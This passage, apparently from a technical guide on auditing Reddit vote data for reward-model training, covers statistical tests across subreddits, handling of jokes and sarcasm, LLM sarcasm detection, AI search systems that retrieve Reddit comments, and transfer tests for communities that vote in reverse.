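The shared effect suggests that jokes hardly affect votes, though they matter a good deal in both communities. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether estimating a separate effect for each community improves the fit to the labels by more than chance would explain. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood, which is about 127 here. With one extra coefficient, anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With SHP's 18 subreddits, each feature has 17 extra coefficients and the threshold is 27.6. An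 auditor who tests many features should use a stricter level, such as 5% divided by the number of features.

The test assumes independent pairs, and pairs from the same thread aren't independent. Dividing the statistic by 5.8, the variance factor from the earlier clustering example, gives a rough correction. The example's corrected statistic is 22, which is still significant. With only 100 joke pairs per subreddit, the correction would reduce the statistic from 12.7 to 2.2, and the difference would no longer be significant.

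Estimates from small subreddits are erratic, and with 18 subreddits, one or two will probably look unusual by chance. A random-slopes model reduces this problem by assuming that the subreddits' effects follow a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ. It then pulls each estimate towards the mean, more strongly when the estimate is uncertain. If β is −0.2 and τ is 0.3, a subreddit with an estimate of +0.4 and a standard error of 0.3 moves halfway to the mean, to +0.1.

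With the mean effect and τ, one could estimate how many subreddits go against the majority on a feature. For example, in Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found a mean effect of −0.37 for prose instead of bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42 across annotators. Most annotators preferred lists, but under the model about 18% preferred prose.

Two choices make the comparison more reliable:

- Train one autoencoder on all the subreddits together, with a cap on pairs from each, so that every feature means the same thing everywhere. A varied dataset may need more than 32 features.
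- Write descriptions for the conventions already on record and have a language model mark the pairs. The autoencoder may never produce a feature for "explains events from inside the story", which is the one that matters most on r/asksciencefiction.

If a feature has a positive effect in one subreddit and a negative effect in another, their labels push a pooled model in opposite directions on that feature. Both effects must be clearly different from zero, since +0.1 and −0.1 with standard errors of 0.2 are no evidence of disagreement. If the effects differ only in size, the pooled model still learns the right direction but gets the strength of the preference wrong in some communities.

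The regression cannot show which subreddit's votes match the target preference. A coefficient that changes sign between subreddits also does not prove that voters have different standards, because the feature itself may differ. For example, jokes might replace the answer in a cooking thread but accompany it in a fiction thread. If every subreddit rewards the same unhelpful feature, the sign will not change, and comparing subreddits will not reveal the problem.

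### Predicting how a community would vote on a rewritten comment

The jokes and serious replies in the regression differ in much more than humour. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to hold everything else constant by rewriting comments. Their method draws on a 1960s social science model that represents a norm as a curve showing how much a group approves of each degree of a behaviour. They applied it to 13 subreddits and six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length.

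1. **Score the comments.** GPT-4 compares pairs of comments on a dimension, for example by choosing the funnier one, and a smaller model learns from its choices. A comment's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
2. **Rewrite them.** Llama 3 produces five versions of each comment, from very serious to very humorous, and tries to keep the content the same. Automatic filters remove about a third of the versions.
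3. **Predict the votes.** For each subreddit, the researchers fine-tune a version of DialogRPT on real scores. It sees the comment, the post's title and the time of posting.
4. **Compare the changes.** They plot the change in predicted votes against the change in the dimension's score.

In the paper's example, a rewrite turns "ty!" into "thank you". The formality score rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted votes rise from 2 to 5, so the method attributes the three extra votes to the increase in formality.

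Nobody voted on the rewritten comments, so the results depend on the vote predictor. Given two real comments, it picked the one with more votes 73.9% of the time on average, but only about 62% of the time when it used the text alone. Most of that difference came from the time of posting, which rewriting doesn't change. The rewriting is also imperfect. Human judges found that 86% of rewrites kept at least roughly the original meaning, and GPT-4o classified 87% of the humour rewrites as having moved in the intended direction.

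Park and colleagues included three science subreddits: r/askscience, which is strictly moderated; r/asksciencediscussion, which is more open; and the parody r/shittyaskscience.

| | r/askscience | r/asksciencediscussion | r/shittyaskscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive comments | Strongly preferred | Strongly preferred | Less strongly preferred |
| Toxic, rude or very casual comments | Disapproved | Disapproved | Disapproved, but less |
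| Humorous comments | Stronger preference than in the other two | Weaker preference | Weaker preference |

The results for supportive and rude comments match the subreddits' rules, as expected, but the humour results do not. The parody subreddit showed only weak preferences on every dimension, including humour, though one would expect it to reward jokes most.

The likely reason is that almost everyone there is already joking. About 130 people wrote in both r/askscience and the parody. By ValueScope's measure, their comments in the parody were funnier by 0.33, more sarcastic by 0.29 and less supportive by 0.31, all large shifts on a scale from 0 to 1. When nearly every comment is a joke, joking gives a comment no advantage, and votes depend on which joke is better. A preference dataset built from the parody would therefore contain few pairs of a joke and a serious answer, and a regression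 on it might show no preference for jokes. An auditor should record how often a feature appears in each community as well as how it affects the votes.

The preference for humour in r/askscience is harder to explain, because the subreddit's rules forbid jokes and memes. Park and colleagues, who call the result "seemingly counter-intuitive", suggest that a funny comment that still obeys the rules is usually a good one. This fits the effect of removals described earlier. The predictor learns about humour only from the jokes that moderators left up, so it may wrongly predict that voters will like any joke.

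The paper is also inconsistent on this point. The main text reports that r/askscience prefers serious comments, based on where predicted approval peaks, but the appendix reports that it prefers humour. Both could be true if approval rose towards both ends of the scale, but the researchers don't say that it did. Until someone checks the predictions against votes on real jokes, an auditor should mark r/askscience's attitude to humour as unknown.

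## Handling jokes and sarcasm

Jokes can spoil a preference label in two ways. First, members may sincerely upvote an ironic answer that is false or harmful because it made them laugh, which trains the reward model to score it as good advice. Second, the vote itself may be ironic, as when members upvote an answer because it is bad or downvote one as part of a game. Reversing the labels can fix only the second problem, though people often treat the two as one.

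### One thread, two kinds of irony

Suppose someone asks how to dry out a wet phone and gets three replies. The table gives invented scores for two communities:

| Reply | Members upvote what is funny | Members upvote the worst advice |
|---|---|---|
| Switch it off, take out the SIM card and leave it in front of a fan for two days | 40 | 2 |
| Put it in a bag of rice | 5 | 20 |
| Microwave it for 30 seconds. I did, and nobody has phoned to bother me since | 400 | 60 |

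If the fan is the most helpful answer and the microwave the least, two of the first community's three labels are wrong because they rank the microwave above the fan and the rice. The third label correctly ranks the fan above the rice. In the second community, all three labels are wrong.

Reversing every label corrects all the errors in the second community. In the first, it corrects the two pairs that include the joke but makes the third wrong. Reversal does more harm in longer threads. If one joke finishes above ten serious replies that voters ranked correctly against each other, 10 labels are wrong and 45 are right, so reversing them all leaves 45 wrong. A developer could reverse only the pairs that a joke won, but someone would have to find the jokes first, and a funny reply that also answers the question may deserve to win.

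The microwave answer beats the fan answer in both communities, so that pair doesn't reveal which kind of irony is at work. The fan and rice answers, neither of which is a joke, do reveal it, because the fan answer beats the rice answer where votes are sincere and loses to it where they are ironic.

Some ironic votes are unrelated to a reply's content. Know Your Meme's *Downvote Bomb the Fourth Comment in The Chain* documents a game that spread on Reddit in 2022, in which users downvote the fourth comment in a chain. Reversing these labels would reward comments for being fourth, so the only remedy is to drop the pairs. SHP should be unaffected because it uses only direct replies to posts, but the game might affect a dataset with nested comments.

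A reward model trained on the microwave reply can learn to score jokes highly if it detects the joke, or to treat microwaving a phone as good advice if it doesn't. Deadpan jokes are riskier because their wording may be indistinguishable from sincere advice.

### How LIMA's creators chose their Reddit data

In 2023, researchers at Meta and three universities fine-tuned a language model on only 1,000 examples, most of them from websites (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, *LIMA*, 2023). They considered answers from Stack Exchange and wikiHow close enough to an assistant's style to collect automatically. But they wrote that highly upvoted answers on Reddit "tend to be humorous or trolling", and that sarcastic comments quite often get more votes than informative ones.

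LIMA says that witty or sarcastic comments on Reddit often get more votes than serious ones, so it used only two subreddits. It took 150 hand-picked examples from r/WritingPrompts, where users complete fictional premises. From r/AskReddit it took 70 questions to test the model but no answers, because the top answers weren't necessarily reliable. LIMA gives no figures for its claim about votes, and Movva and colleagues later measured only a slight advantage for jokes in SHP-2. Picking examples by hand is practical for 150 examples but not for SHP's 385,563 pairs.

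### What the "/s" marker misses

Some Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s". In *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017) used this marker to build SARC, a collection of 533 million Reddit comments from January 2009 to April 2017. About 1.3 million of them, or 0.25%, have the marker. To reduce errors, the researchers included a comment only if its author had used "/s" that month or earlier. They also left out replies to sarcastic comments, which often continue the sarcasm without marking it.

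They then checked 500 marked and 500 unmarked comments by hand. In 1.0% of the marked comments, "/s" was part of the sentence and didn't indicate sarcasm. Of the unmarked comments, 2.0% were clearly sarcastic. Nearly all of the 533 million comments are unmarked, so the second rate implies about 10.6 million unmarked sarcastic comments, or eight for every marked one. This estimate rests on only ten comments, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 14.

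Searching a dataset for "/s" will find perhaps one in nine of its sarcastic comments. The share is probably lower on Reddit as a whole, since SARC covers only people who use the marker, and fewer than 1% of authors in a July 2014 sample used it.

Khodak and colleagues explain that people omit "/s" when they don't know about it or think their sarcasm is obvious. A joke that 400 people upvoted was probably obvious to most of them, so jokes that win preference pairs may be especially unlikely to include "/s". A classifier trained on SARC learns sarcasm mostly from comments whose writers thought readers might miss it. The full collection also contains about eight sarcastic comments labelled sincere for every one labelled sarcastic.

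SARC's balanced version reduces this problem by matching each marked comment with one unmarked reply from the same conversation. Five people tried to pick the sarcastic comment in 100 such pairs. They were right 81.6% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92%. On pairs from r/politics, a simple classifier that counted words and two-word phrases reached 76.5%, compared with 83% for the average person. Its strongest clues included "obviously", "clearly" and "totally", which also occur in confident, sincere answers. Scores helped little because they were similar for sarcastic and sincere comments.

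Accuracy on balanced data can also be a misleading guide to how a classifier will perform on a forum. Suppose it correctly identifies 83% of sarcastic comments and 83% of sincere ones. About 225 of 10,000 comments would be sarcastic at the rates found in SARC. The classifier would flag 187 of these, along with 1,662 sincere comments, so nine in ten flags would be wrong.

### How well language models recognise sarcasm

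*SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) found that language models did worse than classifiers trained specifically on sarcasm. Cheap models have since become very good at recognising clear cases. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 low-cost models on short posts about academic research. Several, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, recognised all 500 subtly sarcastic posts. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4%.

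The choice of model therefore matters a lot. In a second set, the average model detected only 52% of the sarcastic posts. One post warmly praised a mindfulness exercise for raising test results by 0.8 points out of 100, and only 11 of the 59 models detected the irony.

These posts are probably easier to classify than real forum replies. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and Haman kept only those that both models and Claude Opus 4.1 classified the same way, which removed the borderline cases. All the sarcasm was exaggerated praise for weak research, which is a different kind of joke from a false household tip given in a deadpan tone.

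Results on real Reddit comments are lower, though they come from older models. *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) tested models on SARC's balanced comments from r/politics. GPT-4 was right 70% of the time without training on the task, and Llama 2 13B reached 83.5% after training on SARC. The Llama result matches the average person's 83%, but the people had the easier task of choosing between two comments, while the models judged one at a time.

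Some of the model's apparent mistakes were unmarked sarcasm, such as the reply "ummmm, awesome!", which SARC counts as sincere. Others came from missing context, as when someone wrote "I'm officially an atheist now" under a post reporting that Morgan Freeman had endorsed Clinton. The joke makes sense only to readers who remember that Freeman played God in a film.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tests, includes a task in which a model must judge whether each of three Reddit replies is sarcastic. The best model tested, GPT-4o, got all three right in 38.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If its errors were independent, it was right about 73% of the time on each reply. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which were built for step-by-step reasoning, scored 28.5% and 24.0%. Current models are probably better, but Haman's near-perfect scores don't show how well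 a model will handle a particular forum.

### Two systems that retrieve Reddit text

The following two cases show what can happen when a system relies on retrieved Reddit comments to answer a question. Neither involves training a reward model on votes.

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, which puts AI-written answers in search results, suggested mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users* traced the advice to an 11-year-old comment by a Reddit user called Fucksmith. Fucksmith posted it in a thread about cheese sliding off pizza and wrote that the glue would "add a little unique flavor", according to The Daily Dot's *Google's news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post*. Fortune (2024) also identified a Reddit joke as the apparent source.

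Google's own account, *AI Overviews*, gives the glue advice as an example of the trouble that "sarcastic or troll-y" forum content can cause, though it doesn't name the comment. It explains that the feature draws on search results rather than only generating text from its training data. Google responded by limiting satire and humour in these answers and using less user-generated content where it could mislead people. The system had taken ironic text literally, which can happen whatever a comment's score.

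In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each, then compared the comments the system used with others in the same threads. A comment's score relative to the rest of its thread was the strongest predictor of selection, and an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds by 2.88. The median selected comment outscored 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the comments the system passed over.

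The researchers also compared the language that voters reward with the language that Reddit Answers selects. Both voters and the system favoured formal writing and disfavoured personal experience and positive emotion. Voters also slightly favoured toxicity and negative emotion, but the system didn't. Among comments with similar scores and positions, it was slightly less likely to choose toxic ones. Reddit Answers therefore filters out a little of what voters reward, whereas a reward model trained directly on votes has no such filter.

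The audit covered ten language features but not humour or sarcasm, so it provides no direct evidence about jokes. The preference for formal writing may exclude some jokes, but a deadpan one written like a serious answer could still get through.

### A screening routine

1. **Flag joke communities by their rules.** The record of conventions should identify forums for insults, word games or deliberately wrong answers. Flag all their pairs, even if the communities are small, because they may supply a large share of the comparisons between jokes and serious replies.
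2. **Flag ironic replies with a classifier.** This step has to cover every community, since *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024) found humour among the highly upvoted comments of all 80 subreddits it studied in 2016, and of all but r/legaladvice in 2022. Flag any reply that ends in "/s". Then give a language model the post and the reply, without the score, and ask whether the reply is joking and whether it also contains a usable answer.
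3. **Have people read a sample of high-scoring flagged pairs.** Choose pairs in which the flagged reply won, and take one pair per thread. High-scoring jokes matter most because one of them can win dozens of pairs. Hide the scores and ask which reply is more helpful.
4. **Check some unflagged pairs too.** These show how many jokes the classifier missed. Pairs of two serious replies also show whether the votes themselves are ironic.

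The second step costs little. One of the best models in Haman's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, cost $1.59 per 50,000 posts. At that price, classifying both replies in every SHP pair would cost about $25, or several times more if the replies are long and the input includes the original posts. The developer should retest the classifier whenever the model changes. Gole and Miranskyy found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 59% in the March 2023 version to 50%, no better than guessing, in the June version.

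Labelling replies with two models can help human readers focus on the ones where the models disagree. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 3 labelled podcast transcripts separately, and people settled the disagreements. But two models can make the same mistake, so the readers should also check some replies on which the models agree.

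At least three people should read each pair. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a study of sarcasm in Yoruba, three annotators marked 31%, 41% and 46% of the same texts as sarcastic. They recognised the same cues but differed in how much evidence they needed. If only one person read each pair, the choice of reader could therefore raise the estimated number of jokes by half.

Suppose a dataset has 20,000 high-scoring pairs and the classifier flags the winner in 1,000 of them. Readers check a random 200 of the flagged pairs and find that 120 of the winners are jokes, which suggests about 600 jokes among all the flagged winners. They also check 300 unflagged pairs and find 6 jokes among the winners. At that 2% rate, the 19,000 unflagged pairs would contain about 380 more, and the classifier would have found about three in five of the jokes. Since the second estimate is based on only six jokes, the number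 missed could be from about 170 to 820.

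## Testing one community's votes against another's

A transfer test checks whether two communities vote on similar grounds. The developer trains a reward model on one community's votes and counts how often it picks the winning reply in the other. If the grounds are similar, the model should be right well over 50% of the time. Accuracy near 50% suggests that the communities reward unrelated qualities, and accuracy reliably below 50% suggests that one of them votes in reverse. Because the test relies only on votes, it can detect a community whose members upvote the worst serious advice, which a joke classifier can't, and it can capture qualities that nobody thought to include in a list of features.

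### Building a transfer matrix

Testing every community's model on every community fills a transfer matrix. In this invented example, the contrarian forum reverses 86% of its labels:

| Trained on | Tested on cooking | Engineering | Contrarian forum | Pun forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 74% | 68% | 37% | 50% |
| Engineering | 68% | 74% | 37% | 51% |
| Contrarian forum | 32% | 32% | 67% | 49% |
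| Pun forum | 51% | 49% | 50% | 70% |

The cooking and engineering models each predict the other forum's votes almost as well as their own forum's. The pun forum's votes follow a pattern, since its own model predicts 70% of them correctly, but that pattern is unrelated to what the other forums reward.

The cooking model predicts the contrarian forum's votes with 37% accuracy (the forum's column), while the contrarian model predicts votes elsewhere with 32% accuracy (its row). The column is closer to 50% because 14% of the forum's labels follow the ordinary convention. These labels don't affect the row if there is enough training data, because the model learns the order given by most of the labels. The contrarian model then ranks replies in fully reversed order, so it scores 32% where an unreversed model would score 68%. A forum that reversed only 60% of its labels would produce the same row,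 so a developer should use the column to estimate how often a community reverses its votes.

For a dataset like SHP, the matrix needs some preparation:

1. Rebuild the pairs in both orders, as in the matching protocol. SHP's later reply always wins, so a model could learn the marks of a late reply, such as a mention of other people's answers, and score above 50% everywhere for that reason alone.
2. Train every model on the same number of pairs, with at most five from each post. Otherwise askengineers, with 57,096 training pairs, will look like a better source than asksocialscience, with 2,706.
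3. Test each model on all of the other communities' pairs, since it has seen none of them. Only the diagonal needs held-out posts. This matters for small subreddits, because askcarguys has 117 pairs in its official test set and 3,503 altogether.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds and average the results. Models that agree on held-out pairs from their own community can still disagree elsewhere.

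### A real matrix for jokes

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, built a matrix from the joke preferences of three audiences: Reddit voters, paid raters hired through Scale AI, and visitors to Humor Arena, a site where people compare machine-written one-liners. A language model compared the two jokes in each pair on 17 features, such as wordplay and a clear punchline, and a regression estimated which features each audience preferred.

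| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Paid raters | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model does little better than guessing on the other two audiences, but the paid raters' model is 72% accurate on Reddit, so Reddit users and the paid raters must share some tastes. The Reddit model probably relied on features of Reddit jokes that are rare elsewhere. A developer should check the accuracy in both directions before concluding that two communities have unrelated criteria.

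The paid raters' model also does better on Reddit (72%) than on its own audience (64%), presumably because the Reddit pairs are easier to predict. Comparisons should therefore run down a column, where the test pairs are the same. A useful summary is the share of the local model's advantage over guessing that an outside model keeps:

share kept = (outside model's accuracy − 50%) / (local model's accuracy − 50%)

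On Reddit jokes, the paid raters' model keeps 22 of the 33 points above chance, or 67%, and the Humor Arena model keeps 33%. A negative share would mean that a model was wrong more often than right. *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features* applied the same idea to predicting which posts would divide opinion. On r/AskMen, a model trained on r/AskWomen scored 55.8% and one trained on r/AskMen itself scored 65.6%, so the r/AskWomen model kept 37% of the advantage over chance. Models that used only the speed and shape of the discussion lost less between communities than models that also used its wording.

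Accuracy below 50% can also come from a bad model. When Tikhonov and Ivanov had the language model score each joke separately, the resulting predictor got 45% when trained and tested on Humor Arena. A voting convention can't explain this, because the training and test votes came from the same people. A row of the matrix is worth reading only if its diagonal cell is clearly above 50%.

### How far below 50% is far enough?

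With n independent pairs, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is √(0.25/n). For 400 pairs it is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 42% is 3.2 standard errors below chance. Random guessing would produce an accuracy that low less than once in a thousand tests.

Clustering by post weakens this result. If the 400 pairs come from 40 posts, ten from each, with the correlation of 0.2 from the earlier example, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the standard error rises to 4.2 points. The 42% is then only 1.9 standard errors below chance, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. A developer can avoid this by taking one pair from each of 400 posts.

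A large matrix will also contain some low cells by chance. SHP's 18 subreddits give 306 off-diagonal cells. If the true accuracy were 50% in all of them, about seven would fall more than two standard errors below 50%. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5%, the developer would need a threshold of about 3.6 standard errors. The 42% result would not reach that threshold even if the pairs were independent.

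Testing whole columns makes more sense. If a community votes in reverse, every model trained on an ordinary community should do badly there, so for each subreddit the developer can train one model on the other 17 and test it on the one left out. This requires 18 tests instead of 306, so the threshold falls to about 2.8 standard errors.

Accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret. The votes may be mostly chance, in which case the local model will do badly too. The outside model may handle the subject poorly. Or the community may agree with the others on one kind of comparison and have opposite preferences on another, so that the two effects cancel. For example, a model that gets 70% on one half of the pairs and 30% on the other has an overall accuracy of 50%. Measuring accuracy separately for the features found earlier, such as jokes and unqualified answers, would reveal this cancellation.

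### A reliability estimate for each community

The transfer test shows that a community's votes are reversed, but a developer may also want to know how many of them are. In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) solved a similar problem for paid annotators, some of whom answer at random or misunderstand the instructions. Their model, Crowd-BT, extends the Bradley–Terry model by estimating each annotator's reliability, the probability that the annotator agrees with the true preference.

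The same model works with a community in place of the annotator. If h is the community's reliability and d is the true difference in reward between replies A and B, the probability that the label favours A is

P = hσ(d) + (1 − h)σ(−d)

This is the earlier formula for evenly spread reversals, with h equal to 1 − e, the share of labels that aren't reversed.

During training, a label in favour of A changes d in proportion to 2h − 1. If h is 0.9, the label raises A's reward relative to B's. If h is 0.5, the label has no effect, so no one has to remove the community's pairs. If h is 0.1, the label lowers A's relative reward. Chen and colleagues stress the difference between spammers, whose answers carry no information, and annotators who are consistently wrong, whose answers are useful once the model reverses them.

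A developer can estimate h without training a new model. Take a reference model that agrees with the votes in a share a of pairs from ordinary communities. On a community with reliability h, its expected accuracy is

s = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a), which gives h = (s − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

Suppose the reference model is right on 75% of ordinary pairs but only 32% of one community's pairs. Then h = (0.32 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.14, so about 86% of the community's labels are reversed. With 400 independent pairs, the 95% interval for h is roughly 0.05 to 0.23. With the clustering described above, it widens to about 0 to 0.29, which is still far below one half.

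### What the estimate assumes

**The reference model would be equally accurate here if people voted normally.** An unfamiliar subject or closer scores could make the community harder to predict. The estimate of h depends heavily on this accuracy, which nobody can observe:

| Assumed accuracy under ordinary voting | Estimated h from a score of 32% |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.05 |
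| 65% | −0.10 (impossible) |

Whether h is above or below one half is much more certain than its exact value. If the reference model would beat guessing under ordinary voting, a true accuracy below 50% means that h is below one half. A negative estimate of h suggests that the assumed accuracy is too low or that the errors aren't random.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same chance of reversal, which is unlikely for a shifted criterion. For example, a community might vote normally between serious replies but always pick the joke when there is one, while the reference communities prefer serious answers. If a fifth of its pairs contain exactly one joke, the reference model might agree with the community's votes on 75% of the other pairs and 25% of these, or 65% overall. The formula then gives an h of 0.8, as if a random fifth of the labels were wrong, but h is actually 1 for four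 fifths of the pairs and 0 for the rest. A developer should therefore estimate h separately for each kind of comparison.

The estimate assumes that ordinary votes are a good standard. Every community will appear reliable if they all reward overconfident answers, because the estimate only compares each community with other voters. Connecting it to the target preference requires people to judge the replies for helpfulness.

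*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) compares Crowd-BT's approach with a signed trust parameter α, which multiplies the reward difference to give P = σ(αd). A negative α reverses the preference, as an h below one half does, but the two models give different probabilities when one reply is clearly better. For a reward difference of 4, the better reply has a 15% chance of winning under Crowd-BT with an h of 0.14, and a 2% chance under the signed model with an α of −1.

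The signed version seems to fit better where most members follow a reversed rule, since a large vote on a pair with an obvious winner would almost always favor the worse option. Crowd-BT's version suits a forum where whole threads depart from the rule, for instance when outsiders arrive from Reddit's front page.

### Why the developer needs trusted pairs

When the developer estimates rewards and reliabilities together, the votes can't determine the sign of the reward differences. Replacing every reward difference d with −d and every h with 1 − h gives exactly the same probabilities. A solution with 17 ordinary communities and one reversed one therefore fits the votes as well as a solution with 17 reversed communities and one ordinary one.

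Chen and colleagues choose between such solutions by starting with every annotator's reliability at 1, assuming that most annotators are good. If that is doubtful, they suggest starting from each annotator's accuracy on a few gold pairs, whose correct answers are known. Gold pairs can come from experts or from the data, for example pairs that more than ten annotators judged with at least 90% agreement.

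A forum dataset offers no such agreement between communities, because two subreddits never judge the same pair. This creates a second ambiguity, because a reward model that can infer the community from the prompt could reverse its rewards for that community's prompts alone. If h also changed to 1 − h for that community, the fit would again be identical. Estimating h on a community left out of the reward model's training avoids most of this problem, since the model can't have learned a special rule for it.

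Fixing the overall sign takes few trusted pairs. If the correct solution agrees with careful readers on 70% of pairs and the reversed solution agrees on 30%, a majority of 25 independent pairs would favor the wrong solution only about 2% of the time. The 50 pairs per community that two readers judged when recording the conventions can serve this purpose and also provide a check on each community's own sign.

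### Comparing whole forums

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They also trained models on separate parts of Stack Exchange. They then tested all of them on preference benchmarks from outside the forums:

| Training data | Human preferences | Objective questions | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
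| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Stack Overflow only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| Mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| All other sections | 62.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 | 72.3 |

The human preferences are votes from LMArena. RMB is a test of helpfulness and harmlessness in which GPT-4 did most of the labelling and people checked the labels.

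The Reddit model predicts human preferences poorly. Its accuracy is 55.1%, about 5 points above chance, compared with nearly 13 points above chance for the Stack Exchange model. Yet it gets 77.0% on RewardBench, 8 points more than the Quora model, so Reddit votes do contain useful information. Each Reddit score also averages over many subreddits. The weak result on human preferences could come from a few subreddits with reversed voting conventions mixed in with ordinary ones, or from many subreddits that each reward something slightly different.

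Models trained on the three parts of Stack Exchange differ by less than 3 points on every benchmark. A model trained only on votes about mathematics predicts preferences between chatbot replies as well as one trained on the whole network. Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences are "domain-agnostic" and that users of one forum vote in the same patterns whatever the topic.

They also showed, without setting out to, what a reversed community's row would look like. They scored the Stack Exchange pairs with a separate reward model, then trained a new model on the pairs where the reply with fewer votes scored clearly higher, using the votes as labels. That model got 37.3% on human preferences and 15.8% on RewardBench. A model trained on pairs where the reply with more votes scored clearly higher got 62.8% and 85.4%, so the two models' scores on each test add up to about 100%. The reversed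 pairs came from ordinary sites rather than a contrarian forum, so a source with good overall accuracy can still contain a large group of pairs that teach the opposite preference.

### Pooled and local models on Reddit

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested how much is lost by ignoring the differences between subreddits. Their benchmark has 75,000 Reddit comments from 2016 and 2017, taken from 15 communities. Three of these, r/askscience, r/AskHistorians and r/legaladvice, are also in SHP. Half the comments scored in the top 5% of their subreddit, and the other half scored below its 70th percentile. (An appendix calls the second group the bottom 30%, which doesn't match this definition.)

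Each model had to tell the two groups apart. Its AUROC (the same measure as the AUC reported earlier for the Reddit features) is the chance that it rates a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one.

| Model | One pooled model | Local models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on text features | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) on text features | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
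| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

BERT and ModernBERT are encoders, small language models that classify text instead of writing it. For the better of the two, training a separate model for each community raises AUROC by only 0.01 over the pooled model. AUROC varied between communities with a standard deviation of 0.04, so this isn't strong evidence of a benefit. But the local models matched the pooled model with about 4,000 training comments each, compared with its 60,000, which suggests that comments from other communities are much less useful than local ones.

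**Opposite signs.** Pooled and local models can score almost equally well overall and still disagree about particular features. An appendix to *VASTU* breaks down the decision-tree model's predictions with SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from its features. These are the average contributions by type of community, where a positive number pushes the prediction towards a high score:

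| Feature | Raises predicted approval | Lowers predicted approval |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, supportive or agreeing language | Advice (+0.121) | Gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048), politics (−0.029) |
| "I" and "me" | Advice (+0.098) | Science (−0.070), Q&A (−0.066) |
| Questions | Q&A (+0.049), science (+0.036) | Advice (−0.067), politics (−0.035) |
| Words about reasoning and certainty | Advice (+0.013) | Politics (−0.037), science (−0.023) |

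The first row fits Lu's results from advice forums. The ranking of features by importance was also fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.71 between subreddits of the same type.

However, these signs are weaker evidence than they look. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value in a given comment and its average value. The mean contribution for a group of communities therefore depends partly on how common the feature is in that group. Even if a pooled model rewarded supportive language everywhere, advice forums would have a positive mean because they contain more of it, and gaming forums would have a negative one. The regression with a separate effect for each subreddit is a better test because it estimates the direction of each effect directly.

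**Prompted models.** In *VASTU*, general-purpose language models prompted to predict which comments a community would like did worse than a far smaller model fine-tuned on votes. GPT-4o, the best prompted model, reached 0.62 when the prompt included the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit. The fine-tuned model, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.71 with the same context. With simple prompts, the general-purpose models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. In a sample of 150 of GPT-4o's errors, common causes were treating short comments as low-effort, penalising harmless swearing and missing in-jokes.

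GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the newest model in the comparison, are well behind current models, so 0.62 is probably not the limit today. But the votes themselves may be part of the difficulty. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models trained directly on text and preferences with models that could use only written criteria and programmed checks. Across 42 tasks, the written criteria captured less of what predicts community votes than of what predicts the choices of editors and prize juries. The gap between the two kinds of model also tended to grow with the number of people judging. If voters reward qualities that are hard to put into words, a prompt that describes the community will leave some of those qualities out.

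This makes a prompted model a risky reference for estimating h. When Tikhonov and Ivanov asked a language model which joke was better, it agreed with Reddit voters on 41% of pairs and with paid raters on 32%. It is much more likely that the model was a poor judge of jokes, or that something went wrong in the comparison, than that most of the paid raters voted backwards, as the second figure would imply if the model were reliable. A reference model needs a clear record of predicting ordinary votes on the same kind of text.

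### Accuracy within SHP

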